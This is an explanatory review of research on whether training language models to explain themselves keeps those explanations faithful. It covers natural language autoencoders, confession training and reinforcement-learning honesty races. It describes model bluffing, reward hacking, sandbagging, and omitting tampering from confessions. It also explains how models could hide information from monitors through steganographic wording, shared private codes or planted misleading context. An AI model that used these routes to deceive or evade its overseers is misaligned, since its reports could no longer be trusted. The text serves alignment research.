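# Whether training a model's self-explanations keeps them tied to its internal computation

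## Self-explanations, and what it means for one to be tied to computation

A large language model is a program that continues text, and some of the text it produces is about itself. When a user asks why it gave an answer, it will normally give a reason, which is often plausible but may have no connection with the calculation behind the answer. Researchers have therefore begun to train models to explain themselves, for instance by describing their internal states or admitting where they ignored an instruction. Such text, whether it comes from the model or a trained copy of it, is called self-explanation. The term is slightly too strong, because it can suggest introspection. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which trains models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own answers, uses it only for the task, without implying that models do the task by introspecting.

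Nobody has settled whether such training makes the explanations truer or only better at earning the reward. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, illustrates the difficulty. It describes a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which consists of two trained copies of a model. The first copy, the verbalizer, is trained to describe what the original model is computing. It receives a list of numbers from the middle of that computation and writes a few short paragraphs of English about it. The second copy, the reconstructor, sees only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the numbers. The closer the rebuilt list is to the real one, the higher the reward for the description.

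One of their prompts was the start of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The verbalizer's text for the end of that line suggested that the next line would end in "rabbit", and a follow-up experiment partly supported that reading. The same text also included a quote about a white jacket that was not in the prompt.

The reward rose during training, but this doesn't show that the descriptions became truer, because the reward calculation compares two lists of numbers and never compares the English with anything. Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), explains that the measure is indirect because nobody knows what such a list of numbers encodes, so nobody can check a description of it directly. A good description is instead defined as one that leads to a good reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that nothing in this objective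 forces the text to be readable, or even related in meaning to the numbers.

### Activations and training

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model used in several of these experiments, each activation has about four thousand numbers. Each layer computes its activations from those of the layer below, and the top layer produces a probability for every possible next token. If the model reaches an answer partly by working out that Dallas is in Texas, that fact must be somewhere in the activations, but the numbers have no labels showing what they represent.

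Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how each layer computes. In supervised fine-tuning, researchers give the model an input and the text it should produce, then adjust the weights to make that text more probable. Reinforcement learning doesn't require researchers to have the right text beforehand. The model writes several attempts, a scoring rule gives each one a number (the reward), and training makes the high-scoring attempts more probable. The rule can be a calculation, a comparison with a known answer, or another language model's verdict.

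A model fine-tuned on bad target texts will reproduce what is bad in them. Under reinforcement learning, a model drifts towards whatever the rule rewards, including text that the rule's designers never had in mind. This drift increases with optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly and for how long training pushes towards a higher reward. Researchers often use fine-tuning first, to get a model writing sensible text, and reinforcement learning afterwards. The NLA has such a warm start, in which both halves learn from ordinary-language summaries of the text before any rewards are given.

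### Four kinds of self-explanation

The NLA's outputs could be called descriptions of activations. Each one covers the model's state at one layer and one position, and the NLA is rewarded only for reconstruction. This is *self*-explanation only in a loose sense, since one copy of the model writes about another. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about its own method, which also trains a copy while the original stays fixed. Training changes the copy's behaviour, so strictly it is explaining the model it used to be. Instead of using reconstruction, this method fine-tunes the copy to reproduce answers from existing interpretability tools. For example, if a direction in the activations is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", the copy should learn to describe it as city names.

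Counterfactual explanations are about behaviour. The model states how its answer would change if part of the input were different, and the experimenter can check this by changing that part. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, put the line "Hint: A" into a multiple-choice question and ran the model with and without it. If the model picks A with the hint and B without it, the correct explanation is that removing the hint would change the answer to B, and they use that explanation as a target for supervised fine-tuning.

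Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, use reinforcement learning and let the model explain itself in its own words. In their example, Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the model has to say why. It answers "to be helpful". The researchers then insert one word, so that Jordan *secretly* stayed late, and the answer changes to "to take credit". The model is rewarded if its explanation mentions the inserted word when the word changed the answer and leaves it out when it did not, so always mentioning the word does not maximize the reward. Cheah and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot see the computation and use the word's observable influence on the answer as a proxy for it.

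A confession is a model's report on its own compliance with instructions. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a scheme in which the model first answers the user, and a further message then prompts it to list the instructions it was under, assess whether the answer met each one, and note where it was unsure. A separate reward model scores only the report's honesty, and this score does not affect the reward for the answer, so the model is not penalised for admitting a violation. In one example, the prompt asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" and "(18)" after its sentences without getting the lengths right, then reported in its confession that it had failed. The reward model can check that confession by counting words. Often, though, it has no independent information about whether the model broke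 a rule, so it scores how well the report supports its account with evidence. OpenAI notes that if such information were available, training could penalise the violation directly.

Chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, is the most familiar of the four but fits the label least well, because training usually rewards the final answer rather than how well the reasoning explains it. The reasoning can therefore take any form that does not interfere with reaching that answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between whether the answer depends on the written steps and whether those steps are explicit enough for an outsider to reach the same answer from them. Either can hold without the other, since a model can write a clean derivation after it has in effect settled on its answer,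 or rely heavily on notes too sketchy for anyone else to follow.

### How the tie can fail

The white jacket was a confabulation, a specific claim that is false or has no support. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example. In the source text, Jonn Hart is the stage name of a man whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's explanation correctly indicates that somebody's real name is coming up, but the names it gives, "Kristopher Ellis" and, a little later, "Tracy Ellzell", are invented.

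Unreadable text is a cruder failure that nobody would mistake for an explanation. It is a jumble of word fragments, but the reconstructor can still rebuild the activation from it. Some early runs by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, without the warm start, ended this way.

Steganography is harder to notice because the text looks ordinary but carries information through something other than its overt meaning. In a hypothetical example, a verbalizer might always list its themes in one order for fiction and another for news, and the reconstructor might learn to infer the genre from the order. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) uses the term "private code" for a related problem, in which a jointly trained writer and reader both rely on a wording even though what it says is false. For example, they might use "the buyer wants a mirror" for every scene with a high price, whether or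 not the scene includes a mirror.

To find such codes, Dingeto checks whether each claim is true and whether it is grounded, meaning that changing the claim changes the reconstructed activation. An invented name is false and ungrounded if replacing it with another doesn't change the reconstruction. A claim that is false but grounded is more suspicious, but it isn't necessarily a code, because a description that names the wrong king from the right dynasty still points any reader to the right dynasty. Dingeto therefore also gives the text to a reconstructor that never trained with the verbalizer. If the false wording helps only the reconstructor that did, it counts as a private code, whether or not there was any intent to deceive.

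Fact-checking will not catch the remaining failure, because every statement in the explanation is true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a model that has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, with an intermediate activation that stands for Texas. The activation could be described as "the state where Dallas is" or as "the Lone Star State". A reconstructor that recovered only Texas would score the two descriptions equally, but only the first gives a reader any idea of how the model got from Dallas to Austin. The same thing can happen with Jordan, if the explanation for "to take credit" dwells on the late hours and the colleague's report and leaves out "secretly".

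### Informative, source-supported and faithful

When people ask whether an explanation is good, they may be asking whether the text carries information about the activation, whether its claims about the input are true, or whether its claims about the computation are true. The answers can differ for the same text.

Information is the easiest to measure. For NLAs, the usual measure is the fraction of variance explained (FVE). An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 means it is perfect. Since the reconstructor might have learned a code used in the explanations, Lek and colleagues also have a separate language model answer questions about the source after seeing only the explanation. They choose questions whose answers are hard to guess from the topic. For example, "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" have the same words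 and topic, so an explanation that mentions only the loan of a book doesn't show who lent it.

A claim is source-supported if the input text confirms it. Lek and colleagues test this by having a judge model split each explanation into single claims and mark each one as supported, contradicted or unsupported, quoting the source for the first two verdicts. The stage-name explanation does badly on this test, but it is still informative because it would tell an outside reader that the passage is about somebody's real name.

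An explanation is faithful if its claims about the model's computation are true. Most of the literature borrows its definition from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), which *NeuroFaith* (2025) quotes as "how accurately the explanation reflects the true reasoning process of the model". Šekrst and Geld make this more exact by requiring that the role the explanation gives to a state be the role the state really plays in producing the output. Others prefer a definition they can test from outside the model. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. That property is useful to measure, but an explanation could have it and still be wrong about the mechanism, so it seems better to treat it as evidence of faithfulness than as faithfulness itself.

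Source support is not a reliable test of faithfulness. "The text asks about Dallas" is source-supported whether the model reasons by way of Texas or has simply memorised the answer. A claim can also be faithful without source support. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLA descriptions of its activations repeatedly mentioned a user whose first language was Russian, though the prompt contained no such information. A judge checking the claim against the prompt would have to mark it unsupported, but if the model was in fact treating the user as Russian, a faithful description should include it.

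A good reconstruction score doesn't show that a description is true either. Šekrst and Geld imagine a description that says a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the state is the model deciding to soften bad news. The list of words may be enough for the reconstructor to rebuild the state's numbers. If the rest of the description were replaced with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as far as the new wording happened to change the rebuilt numbers.

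Testing a claim about what an internal state does requires interfering with that state. Šekrst and Geld use as their benchmark an experiment that put the Dallas question to Claude Haiku 3.5, a smaller Anthropic model. Researchers found an internal feature that seemed to represent Texas, suppressed it, and put one for California in its place. The model then answered "Sacramento", which there would have been little reason to expect if the researchers had misinterpreted the feature. But they have to repeat the work for each prompt, and even this test is somewhat imperfect, because they located the feature in a more readable substitute that they had trained to imitate the original model.

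Psychologists have had similar trouble with people's self-explanations. In the choice-blindness experiments that Šekrst and Geld recount, participants picked the more attractive of two faces. The experimenters covertly swapped the faces on some trials, and many participants then gave reasons for a choice they had not made. The experimenters could tell because they had a record of the real choice, but no such record exists for most of what goes on inside a language model.

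Counterfactual explanations partly avoid this problem. We can measure whether a hint changed the answer by removing the hint. But a hint can change an answer through more than one internal process, and removing it doesn't show which process was involved. Some of Li and colleagues' questions address the model's internals more directly by asking what the output would become if an activation from one prompt replaced the corresponding activation in another. The answers to these questions can also be measured, but the questions are much narrower than "what is the model thinking here?"

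Most experiments on open-ended descriptions of activations measure how much information the descriptions carry and whether the source supports them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' study of false claims covers claims about the input text, not about the model's cognition. Lek and colleagues limit their confabulation scores in the same way. Dingeto uses "faithfulness" to mean that a claim is true of the activation and grounded in it, and does not address what the model goes on to compute.

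## The argument that truthful explanation is the easiest thing to learn

Researchers who expect training to keep explanations truthful usually claim only that fooling the reward takes more work than telling the truth. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), who worked on OpenAI's confession training, make this argument most clearly in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*. They admit that a model can trick the judge that scores its confession, and point out that confessions would be unnecessary if nothing could trick the judge. They hypothesise that honesty is the "path of least resistance", meaning the easiest way for the model to maximise its expected reward for the confession.

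OpenAI had made a similar claim when it announced the method a month earlier. It argued that a truthful account can be supported with evidence, whereas a false one requires inventing a coherent story that also convinces the judge. OpenAI called this a key assumption.

Both statements are about confessions, and the reasoning needs more spelling out if it is to cover descriptions of activations or counterfactual explanations too. A fuller version would go like this:

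1. The reward rises with how much the explanation conveys about the model.
2. The model already represents the facts in question, in a form that its language output can use.
3. Training starts from a model that writes ordinary language, in which words have their usual meanings.
4. Training settles on the nearest route to a higher reward.

If all of this holds, the model should end up reporting what it already represents, using words with their existing meanings. Suppose an activation stands for Texas. A verbalizer that writes "Texas" and a reconstructor that reads "Texas" both use an association they had before training began. They could learn to use "teapot" for Texas instead, but writing "teapot" wouldn't improve the reconstruction until the reconstructor associated the word with Texas, and it wouldn't learn that association until the verbalizer used the word that way.

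### How safe the premises are

The reward rises with true content only if researchers set it up that way. Confession training has an unusual advantage here because it rewards the confession separately from the task. Barak and colleagues compare this to an anonymous tip line on which the model can turn itself in and still keep the reward it got by cheating. The NLA's reward is less closely tied to truth.

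Only the rewards are separate, though. *Split Personality Training* (2026) points out that confession training changes the same weights that produce ordinary answers, so it could in theory make those answers worse. The paper's method puts the honest reporting in a small add-on to the network, which is inactive while the main model writes.

The premise about knowledge has some support. *Split Personality Training* cites earlier experiments as showing that models have privileged access to facts about themselves, with causal evidence connecting their self-reports to their internal states. But a fact in the activations helps only if the part of the model that writes the text can use it. Barak and colleagues hope that confessions benefit here, because the model writes them with the same weights and can still draw on the activations it had while answering, but they had not yet measured how much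 this helps. Sometimes the model also lacks the knowledge. When OpenAI's model failed to confess, it was usually because the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not noticed its mistake.

A language model starts out using words in their usual senses, but it also starts out writing what people tend to write, which isn't always true. The 2022 essay *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* gives the example of asking a model what happens if you break a mirror. A weak model answers that the mirror is broken, and a more advanced one answers that you get seven years of bad luck. The advanced model gives this answer because it learned to continue text, and people do say this about mirrors. If asked whether the answer was true, it might well reply that it is only a superstition, so the problem isn't ignorance. Starting from ordinary language makes it unlikely that a model's words will take on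 arbitrary new meanings, but it does much less to prevent fluent, conventional falsehoods.

### Three meanings of "simplest"

The idea that training favors the simplest way of explaining is ambiguous. A way of explaining can be simple in at least three senses, and the simplest in one sense may not be the simplest in another.

The rule for truthful explanation may be short enough to write in a few words or a little code. "Report what you computed" is a short phrase, but the length of the full rule depends on what the model already represents. If the model has a usable representation of the fact, the rule only has to point to it. Otherwise the rule must include a way to work the fact out, and it may then be longer than "write what the judge expects". The argument from brevity therefore assumes that the model already represents the facts.

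A way of explaining may instead be easy to learn because it is near the starting weights, so training has to change very little to reach it. The premise about ordinary language depends on this sense of "easy". "Write out the largest numbers in the activation as digits" is a very short rule and might earn a good reconstruction score, but an ordinary language model is far from following it because it has had no practice reading off its own activations. Researchers can also directly keep the trained model close to the starting model with a KL penalty, which penalizes text that the starting model would have been unlikely to write.

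In the online discussion of Barak and colleagues' post, a commenter offered a version of the argument in which truthful explanation is easy to learn because the model starts close to it. A model that has learned to predict human writing can imitate many sorts of people, and the commenter thought these might well include someone who honestly reports everything they have done. Training would only have to make that character more prominent, and once it was dominant, a few mistaken rewards would not dislodge it.

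Lastly, a way of explaining may be easy for training to find. This is hardly a problem in supervised fine-tuning, because researchers supply the text they want. Under reinforcement learning, the model has to sometimes produce the right kind of explanation on its own, and those attempts have to score better than its other outputs at the time. The premise that training settles on the nearest route therefore requires that the route be easy to find as well as near. An honest confession could be short to specify and close to the starting weights, but the model could still fail to learn it if its first honest attempts scored lower than its first lies.

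### When reinforcement learning finds the honest answer

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) worked out when this happens and tested the result on small models. In one of their tasks, a model has to say whether a Python function is correct. If it says the function is buggy, it must give an input on which the function fails, which a checker then tests. If it says the function is correct, it gets a reward without any check, because tests can't prove that a function is correct. The model can therefore bluff by calling a buggy function correct, which always earns a reward *b*. An honest attempt at a counterexample earns a different reward, *r*, but only if the counterexample works, which happens with probability *p*.

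The training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to the same prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. If *k* of the *n* answers are bluffs, the expected average is (*kb* + (*n* − *k*)*pr*)/*n*. A bluff differs from this average by (*n* − *k*)(*b* − *pr*)/*n*, and an honest attempt by *k*(*pr* − *b*)/*n*. When one difference is positive the other is negative, so any group that contains both kinds of answer favours honesty if *pr*/*b* is above 1 and bluffing if it is below 1. A group made up entirely of bluffs does not reinforce honesty because it contains no honest answers.

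Barak and colleagues make essentially the same comparison. In their example, a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem and a 50% chance of tricking the judge, so tricking the judge is the better policy for the answer. Lying in the confession might also work half the time. But the model can easily show how it hacked the test, and if the judge accepts that admission more than half the time, an honest confession earns more reward on average.

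The results fit the arithmetic fairly well. Bottman and Oblomkov tried seven combinations of task and starting model, including logic puzzles and school mathematics, and honesty had not collapsed by the end of any run with *pr*/*b* above 1. However, *p* depends on the model's skill, so the same rewards can favour honesty in one model and bluffing in another. On the harder logic puzzles, one model started with a success rate of 0.66. With *r* set at 1.39 times *b*, *pr*/*b* was 0.92, and none of three runs stayed mostly honest. After extra training raised the success rate to 0.77, the same rewards gave a *pr*/*b* of 1.07, and all three runs stayed mostly honest.

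The success rate also changes during training, which is why Bottman and Oblomkov call honesty a race. Just below the threshold, bluffs start to replace honest attempts, but the remaining honest attempts get better with practice. At a ratio of 0.95 on the easier puzzles, honesty fell in all four runs with a real checker and then recovered to between 68% and 85%. Bottman and Oblomkov also ran a version that rewarded honest attempts at random, with the same expected reward at the start. Honesty collapsed in every such run, because getting better at the task no longer increased the reward. Two rewards that look equally favourable to honesty at the start of training can therefore lead to opposite results.

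"Correct" is a bluff on buggy programs but the right answer on correct ones. When training rewards it on correct programs, the model becomes more likely to give it on buggy ones too. To allow for this, Bottman and Oblomkov raise the threshold from 1 to 1 + *κ*, where *κ* measures how strongly the other programs push the model towards the shared answer. On the programming task, the threshold started at about 2.1. At a ratio of 1.25, honesty first fell almost to zero and was still recovering when training ended. Confessions seem open to the same problem, though this is only an analogy because Bottman and Oblomkov didn't train them. A model that follows most of its instructions is usually right to write "fully complied", and learning to write that when it is true could make the model more likely to write it when it is false.

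A larger reward for honesty does not always help either. At a ratio of 3, the two programming models found most of the bugs, but they also began to report bugs that did not exist. They recognized only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct, down from 80% and 74% before this training. The equivalent in a confession would be admitting to violations that never happened.

Bottman and Oblomkov also examined ten models whose honesty had collapsed on the easier logic puzzles. Before reinforcement learning, they had fitted a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to tell whether a puzzle's conclusion followed. They then applied the same probe, unchanged, to the collapsed models. Given a random pair of puzzles, one with a conclusion that followed and one without, the probe still ranked them correctly 92% to 99% of the time. The models therefore still represented the truth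 after they had stopped reporting it. This supports the premise about knowledge, at least in one narrow task, but it also means that training won't necessarily lead a model to report the knowledge it has.

### OpenAI's results

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking, a frontier model at the time, to write confessions. The judge can score a confession without ground truth on whether the model complied, so developers can add confessions to all of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning without building special tests of honesty. Barak and colleagues see this as an important practical advantage.

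OpenAI also tested the model on datasets unlike those in its training, designed to make it scheme, hallucinate, break instructions and reward hack (get a high score without doing the task as intended). Averaged over these evaluations, the probability that the model failed to comply and then did not confess was 4.4%. By OpenAI's wording, this is a share of all answers rather than of violations. If the model had misbehaved in a fifth of its answers, it would have left 22% of its violations unconfessed. Confessions also remained effective when the model answered without a chain of thought, which suggests that they don't depend on legible written reasoning.

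The most direct test of the "least resistance" idea used a deliberately weak judge that was bad at counting. OpenAI used this judge to reward both the answers and the confessions on tasks that included the letter with alternating sentence lengths. The model learned to exploit the judge in its answers, for example by giving false word counts in the letter. Its score from the weak judge rose while its accuracy, according to a stronger evaluator, fell. The confessions improved over the same period. By the end, when the model had broken the word limits, it admitted this nearly 100% of the time, although the judge of the confessions was just as easy to fool.

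The result is impressive, but the case is about as favourable as one could choose. A model that has failed to count to twelve can say so in one sentence, and even a judge that counts badly can check a particular sentence that the confession identifies. Barak and colleagues explain the result in much the same way. Finding every problem in an answer is harder than verifying one that the model has already identified, and they expect the difference to be greatest when the misbehaviour is blatant.

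They later analysed a newer, somewhat improved training run and sorted the confessions into five categories, from a clear admission of the relevant misbehaviour to an explicit denial. Training made little difference when there was nothing to confess, because the untrained model was already mostly right. When there was something to confess, the main change was that more confessions admitted failing an objective and fewer expressed uncertainty about whether the bad behaviour had happened.

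After confession training, however, the model did worse on one evaluation. It tested for sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability, by telling the model that a score above 50% would prevent its deployment. Most of the apparent failures were borderline cases in which the model admitted submitting wrong answers but did not explicitly say it had done so to stay below the threshold. This omission matters little for catching broken instructions, but it leaves out most of what we wanted to know about why the model behaved as it did.

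In the discussion of the post, a member of the confession team agreed that confessions are currently better at revealing what a model did than why. Finding out why generally requires an intervention, such as running the same prompt without the warning about deployment. In a separate comparison consistent with this, Barak and colleagues gave a monitoring model either another model's chain of thought or its confession, and asked it to detect things such as whether a hint or a bias had influenced the answer. In many cases the monitor did worse with the confession, though in some it did better. They did not find this surprising, because they had designed confessions to report wrongdoing rather than influence.

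### Whether the gains were gains in honesty

A model can write better confessions without becoming more honest, for instance by being more thorough. A researcher at Anthropic who had worked on similar training raised this possibility soon after OpenAI published. The untrained model already confessed fairly well, and OpenAI's tests provoked bad behaviour in the answer without necessarily giving the model a reason to lie about it afterwards. OpenAI had found no deliberate omissions when it analysed the trained model's errors. In response to the researcher, the confession team repeated the analysis on the model from before training and found none there either, which suggests that training didn't improve the confessions by stopping the model from hiding things.

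The team accepted that improved thoroughness might explain the results, but did not rule out that honesty had improved as well. They noticed that the judge tended to prefer longer confessions, which give the model more chances to mention the relevant violation, but also to admit to something it did not do. Such false admissions rose slightly on some evaluations. Simple overfitting to the judge seems unlikely, because the training judge was instructed to score accuracy in general, while the evaluation judge checked for a specific misbehaviour. A confession that scored well in training would therefore not automatically pass the evaluation.

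The experiment with the weak judge is harder to dismiss, because the model did learn to deceive. But it lacked a control run with the same training on answers and none on confessions. The team expected confession accuracy to stay flat in such a run. The Anthropic researcher thought it might have risen, since a model that learns a trick may also become better at recognising it. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from rewarding honesty.

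Results from related methods are mixed. In one, described in *Split Personality Training*, models trained to admit factual mistakes on simple questions also admitted to hidden objectives in quite different tests. But the Anthropic researcher reported that this training had also taught the models to make the mistakes, and that training on honest admissions alone had almost no effect, so training seems to need some actual dishonesty to correct. The researcher's group had also tried to create a section of the output that would contain only honest statements, but the model told the same lies there as elsewhere. None of the group's attempts to set the section apart worked better than training the model to be more honest in general. The researcher was still optimistic that a separate honest channel was possible.

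An independent reproduction with a much smaller model, of about 8 billion weights, gives limited support to OpenAI's main finding. The model kept cheating while its confessions became more honest. Instructions pressuring it to be dishonest did not change this, except for an explicit jailbreak (a prompt written to override the model's training). Honesty also depended heavily on whether the model could check its own work, which again suggests that many bad confessions come from ignorance.

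### When the model reports that all is well

Another commenter granted that the argument is probably right about today's models but did not expect it to hold for much longer. The commenter worried about misbehaviour that people would hardly notice, such as tampering with the measurements they use to judge the work. A model asked to confess might write what a person would write after looking at the same measurements, which is that everything is fine. It might do this because it is scheming, or just because that is what it learned to write.

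In this situation, honesty loses both of its supposed advantages. The starting point doesn't favour it, because a model trained on human text has had at least as much practice at writing what a person would say as at reporting on its own activations. Honesty is also no longer easy to verify. Barak and colleagues' point about verification applies to admissions, which give the judge a definite claim to check. To check a report that nothing went wrong, the judge has to search the whole answer for problems, which is the difficult task that confessions were supposed to avoid.

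The commenter gave an example in which the judge has a 0.1% chance of noticing the tampering by itself, and a 5% chance of failing to understand a truthful explanation of it and marking the confession as inaccurate. Confessing is then fifty times as likely to lose the model some reward as leaving the tampering out. The model could admit to a few small faults, appear candid and get full marks. A large bonus for the most serious accurate admission might fix this, but only if the judge had a reasonable chance of understanding the admission.

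One critic complained that the whole approach had rediscovered the starting point of a contest held four years before. The contest was about eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of training a capable AI to report honestly what it believes. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* records 197 proposals, 32 of which won prizes, and sorts the main families of proposals by the counterexamples to them. This history also answers the suggestion that an honest character inside the model could survive some mistaken rewards. Whenever a truthful report earns a reward, the report that a human judge would have expected earns it too, and in some cases only the expected report does. Such mistakes all favor the expected report, so they don't cancel out as random mistakes might.

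In reply, a member of the confession team argued that a model would have to predict the judge almost perfectly to lie safely. If it is at all unsure what the judge will catch, admitting the violation is safer, because it can supply evidence and the judge is very likely to believe it. The team was also considering giving the judge more computation than the model and heavily penalising the omission of any tampering or doubtful decision. This is a good answer for violations that the judge would recognise once shown them, but it doesn't address the case in the commenter's numbers, where the model is uncertain about the judge and silence is still the better choice because conveying the truth is harder than detecting the omission.

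The team member also suggested that honest confession might become a reflex. Similarly, if developers trained a model to put an exclamation mark after every "apple", even a very capable model could be unable to stop itself. A model with something to hide might respond by planting misleading material in its own context, so that its later, honest confession would be wrong. The team member said that nobody yet knows how to prevent this, but thought it would be real progress if models had to resort to it.

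A reflex would also have to carry over to violations that training never included. One commenter proposed planting subtle opportunities to cheat, so that the judge would know in advance what an honest report should contain. This might work for ordinary failures, but a model that was scheming competently could recognise the planted cases and be honest only in those. Testing the result is difficult for a similar reason. Researchers can check confessions only for kinds of misbehaviour they have seen the model commit, so if they have never seen it do anything seriously wrong, they have little evidence about whether it would confess to serious misbehaviour.

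## The argument that optimisation produces codes, nonsense or convenient stories

Researchers who distrust trained explanations mostly accept that a language model starts out writing readable English, but they worry about what happens to that English once training rewards it for helping with a task. Roger (2022), in *By Default, GPTs Think In Plain Sight*, argued that a model trained only to predict human text will reason in words that people can follow, because human text contains very little reasoning that a determined reader could not decipher. To hide something, the model would also have to work out why and how to hide it, which probably takes more steps than it can fit into computing one token. Roger expected reinforcement learning to remove this protection, because any accident of wording that earns more reward becomes more frequent, so a code can develop without planning.

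Critics fear that optimisation will produce hidden messages, private conventions, unreadable text, or explanations that repeat what the person judging them already believes. *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs* similarly divides the ways a chain of thought can mislead a monitor into steganography, linguistic drift and "dazzling", which means persuading the monitor that bad behaviour is benign. It recommends not calling linguistic drift steganography, which seems sensible because readers can tell that something is wrong with gibberish, whereas steganography is meant to go unnoticed.

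### Spare capacity in wording

English has many ways to express one thought. Ray (2022), in *Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning*, gives the example of hunger, which a speaker can report directly or by mentioning a grumbling stomach. Ray calls this surplus the "null space" of language and includes synonyms, punctuation, word order, spelling and capital letters in it.

Suppose an explanation has ten places where the writer can choose between two equivalent wordings, such as "big" and "large". Each place doubles the number of possible versions, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions with the same overt meaning. To a reader who knows the convention, the choice of version carries log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.

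Ten bits is tiny compared with an activation of four thousand numbers, but it is enough to pick one topic from a list of 1,024. A few paragraphs of English have far more than ten places where the writer can choose between two equivalent wordings. However, each choice carries a full bit only if both wordings are equally natural. If the writer has to use the more common one nine times in ten to sound normal, each place carries only about 0.47 bits, and ten places carry fewer than 5. Truly equivalent wordings may also be rarer than they seem. A commenter on Ray's essay pointed out that people hear a difference between ways of saying one is hungry, for instance in what they suggest about the speaker's mood.

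Spare capacity makes a code possible but does not by itself produce one. Ray imagines a model that sees a hint about the right answer at the first step of its reasoning and then loses access to it. The developers train the model on its successful chains of thought. At first its choices of wording are random, but by chance some of them correlate with the hint in the successful chains, and training strengthens the correlation. A KL penalty discourages this, though least where the starting model gave the alternative wordings similar probabilities. Ray stresses that the model need not be deceptive or have any idea what a reader knows.

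A commenter on Roger's essay described how a code could start from something even smaller. Human raters like short, correct answers, but a model may be unable to work out 42 × 42 without writing down the steps. Suppose it has two candidate answers, and writing "a" in its opening remarks happens to make it more likely to give the lower one, while "an" favours the higher. If it writes "a" and correctly gives the lower answer, the reward strengthens both the use of "a" and its link to the lower answer. The placement of commas might later add a second signal, so that the code could distinguish four candidates instead of two. The commenter imagined the code eventually reaching about 25 bits, enough to distinguish more than 33 million cases, inside a bland sentence about being a language model.

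The story leaves out one step. Rewarding "a" together with the lower answer helps with the next problem only if the model writes "a" more often when the lower answer is right. Some partial calculation of the answer must therefore already affect the choice of article. This is possible, because a model does a lot of computation at every token and most tokens are easy to predict, but the requirement makes the first step less likely than the story suggests.

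Another commenter, on Ray's essay, asked why a code would earn more reward than a plain statement when a model that knows the answer can just state it. The commenter was more worried about a model that reads a passage, takes notes, and later has to answer questions from the notes alone. The NLA is much closer to this note-taking case, because its reconstructor has only the text. Plain statements still earn reward there, so a code adds reward only by conveying information that ordinary words can't convey in the space available. But an activation probably contains a good deal of such information.

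Participants also disagreed about where hidden information would go. One argued that language models' grammar is much more fixed than their subject matter, so training would more readily change what the text is about than its punctuation. If this is right, codes in punctuation are less of a concern, but the explanations could still be untrue, because their content can carry a code too.

The Alignment Research Center had reached this point in its 2022 contest on eliciting latent knowledge. Many entrants proposed rewarding a reporter (a model that answers questions about another model's latent knowledge) if its answers were useful to a second AI. In the most common version, the second AI had to predict the activations of the model being reported on from those answers. This is very nearly the design of the NLA, which came four years later. The organisers' first objection was that the reporter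 could put information into phrasing and syntax. Some entrants responded by stripping the answers down to their content or by requiring them to be consistent with each other.

The harder objection concerned facts that people can't check, such as, in the organisers' extreme example, what is happening on the dark side of the moon. If nothing else depends on the answer, the reporter can choose whichever answer gives the second AI the most information about the activations. Ten such yes-or-no details can encode 10 bits, the same as ten choices between two synonyms, but paraphrasing doesn't remove them. The organisers treated this as an additional pessimistic assumption, because it may be computationally hard to encode much information in a story that also has to be plausible and consistent. NLA explanations contain many invented details. To find out whether any of them work as a code, researchers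 have to measure whether the reconstructor uses them.

### A writer and a reader with the same habits

It would be hard for the two halves of an NLA to develop an arbitrary code, such as "teapot" for "Texas", because changing only one half would not improve the reconstruction. But they may not need to invent a code, because they are copies of one model and share any odd associations it picked up in training. For example, the model might associate a certain turn of phrase with legal documents, though no person would. If the verbalizer used that phrase, the reconstruction would improve immediately, because the other half would already have the same association.

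In 2026, an online critic of the method gave a more alarming example. An unnecessary adjective in the explanation's second sentence could come to mean that Claude secretly wants to kill everyone. The reconstruction would be very good, but a person reading the explanation would not know what the adjective meant.

This is an extreme case, and it requires the model to have such a wish. But shared habits could mislead people even without one. People take no part in the exchange, so nothing corrects the pair if "cautious tone" comes to mean something that a human reader would never call cautious. People may misunderstand the text even if every word matters to the reconstruction.

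Training for reconstruction can also produce unreadable text. If the reconstructor works as well without articles, verb endings and word order, the verbalizer can drop them without making reconstruction worse, and repeating a useful word six times may even improve it. Only the verbalizer's starting point in training, or some additional constraint, favours sentences.

A model may also inherit a code from an earlier one. Roger warned that developers often train new models on text from older ones. If an older model had developed a code, a newer one would have to learn it to predict that text. The newer model would then begin reinforcement learning with the code already available, so we could no longer assume that its words start out with only their ordinary meanings.

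### Hidden photographs and drifting English

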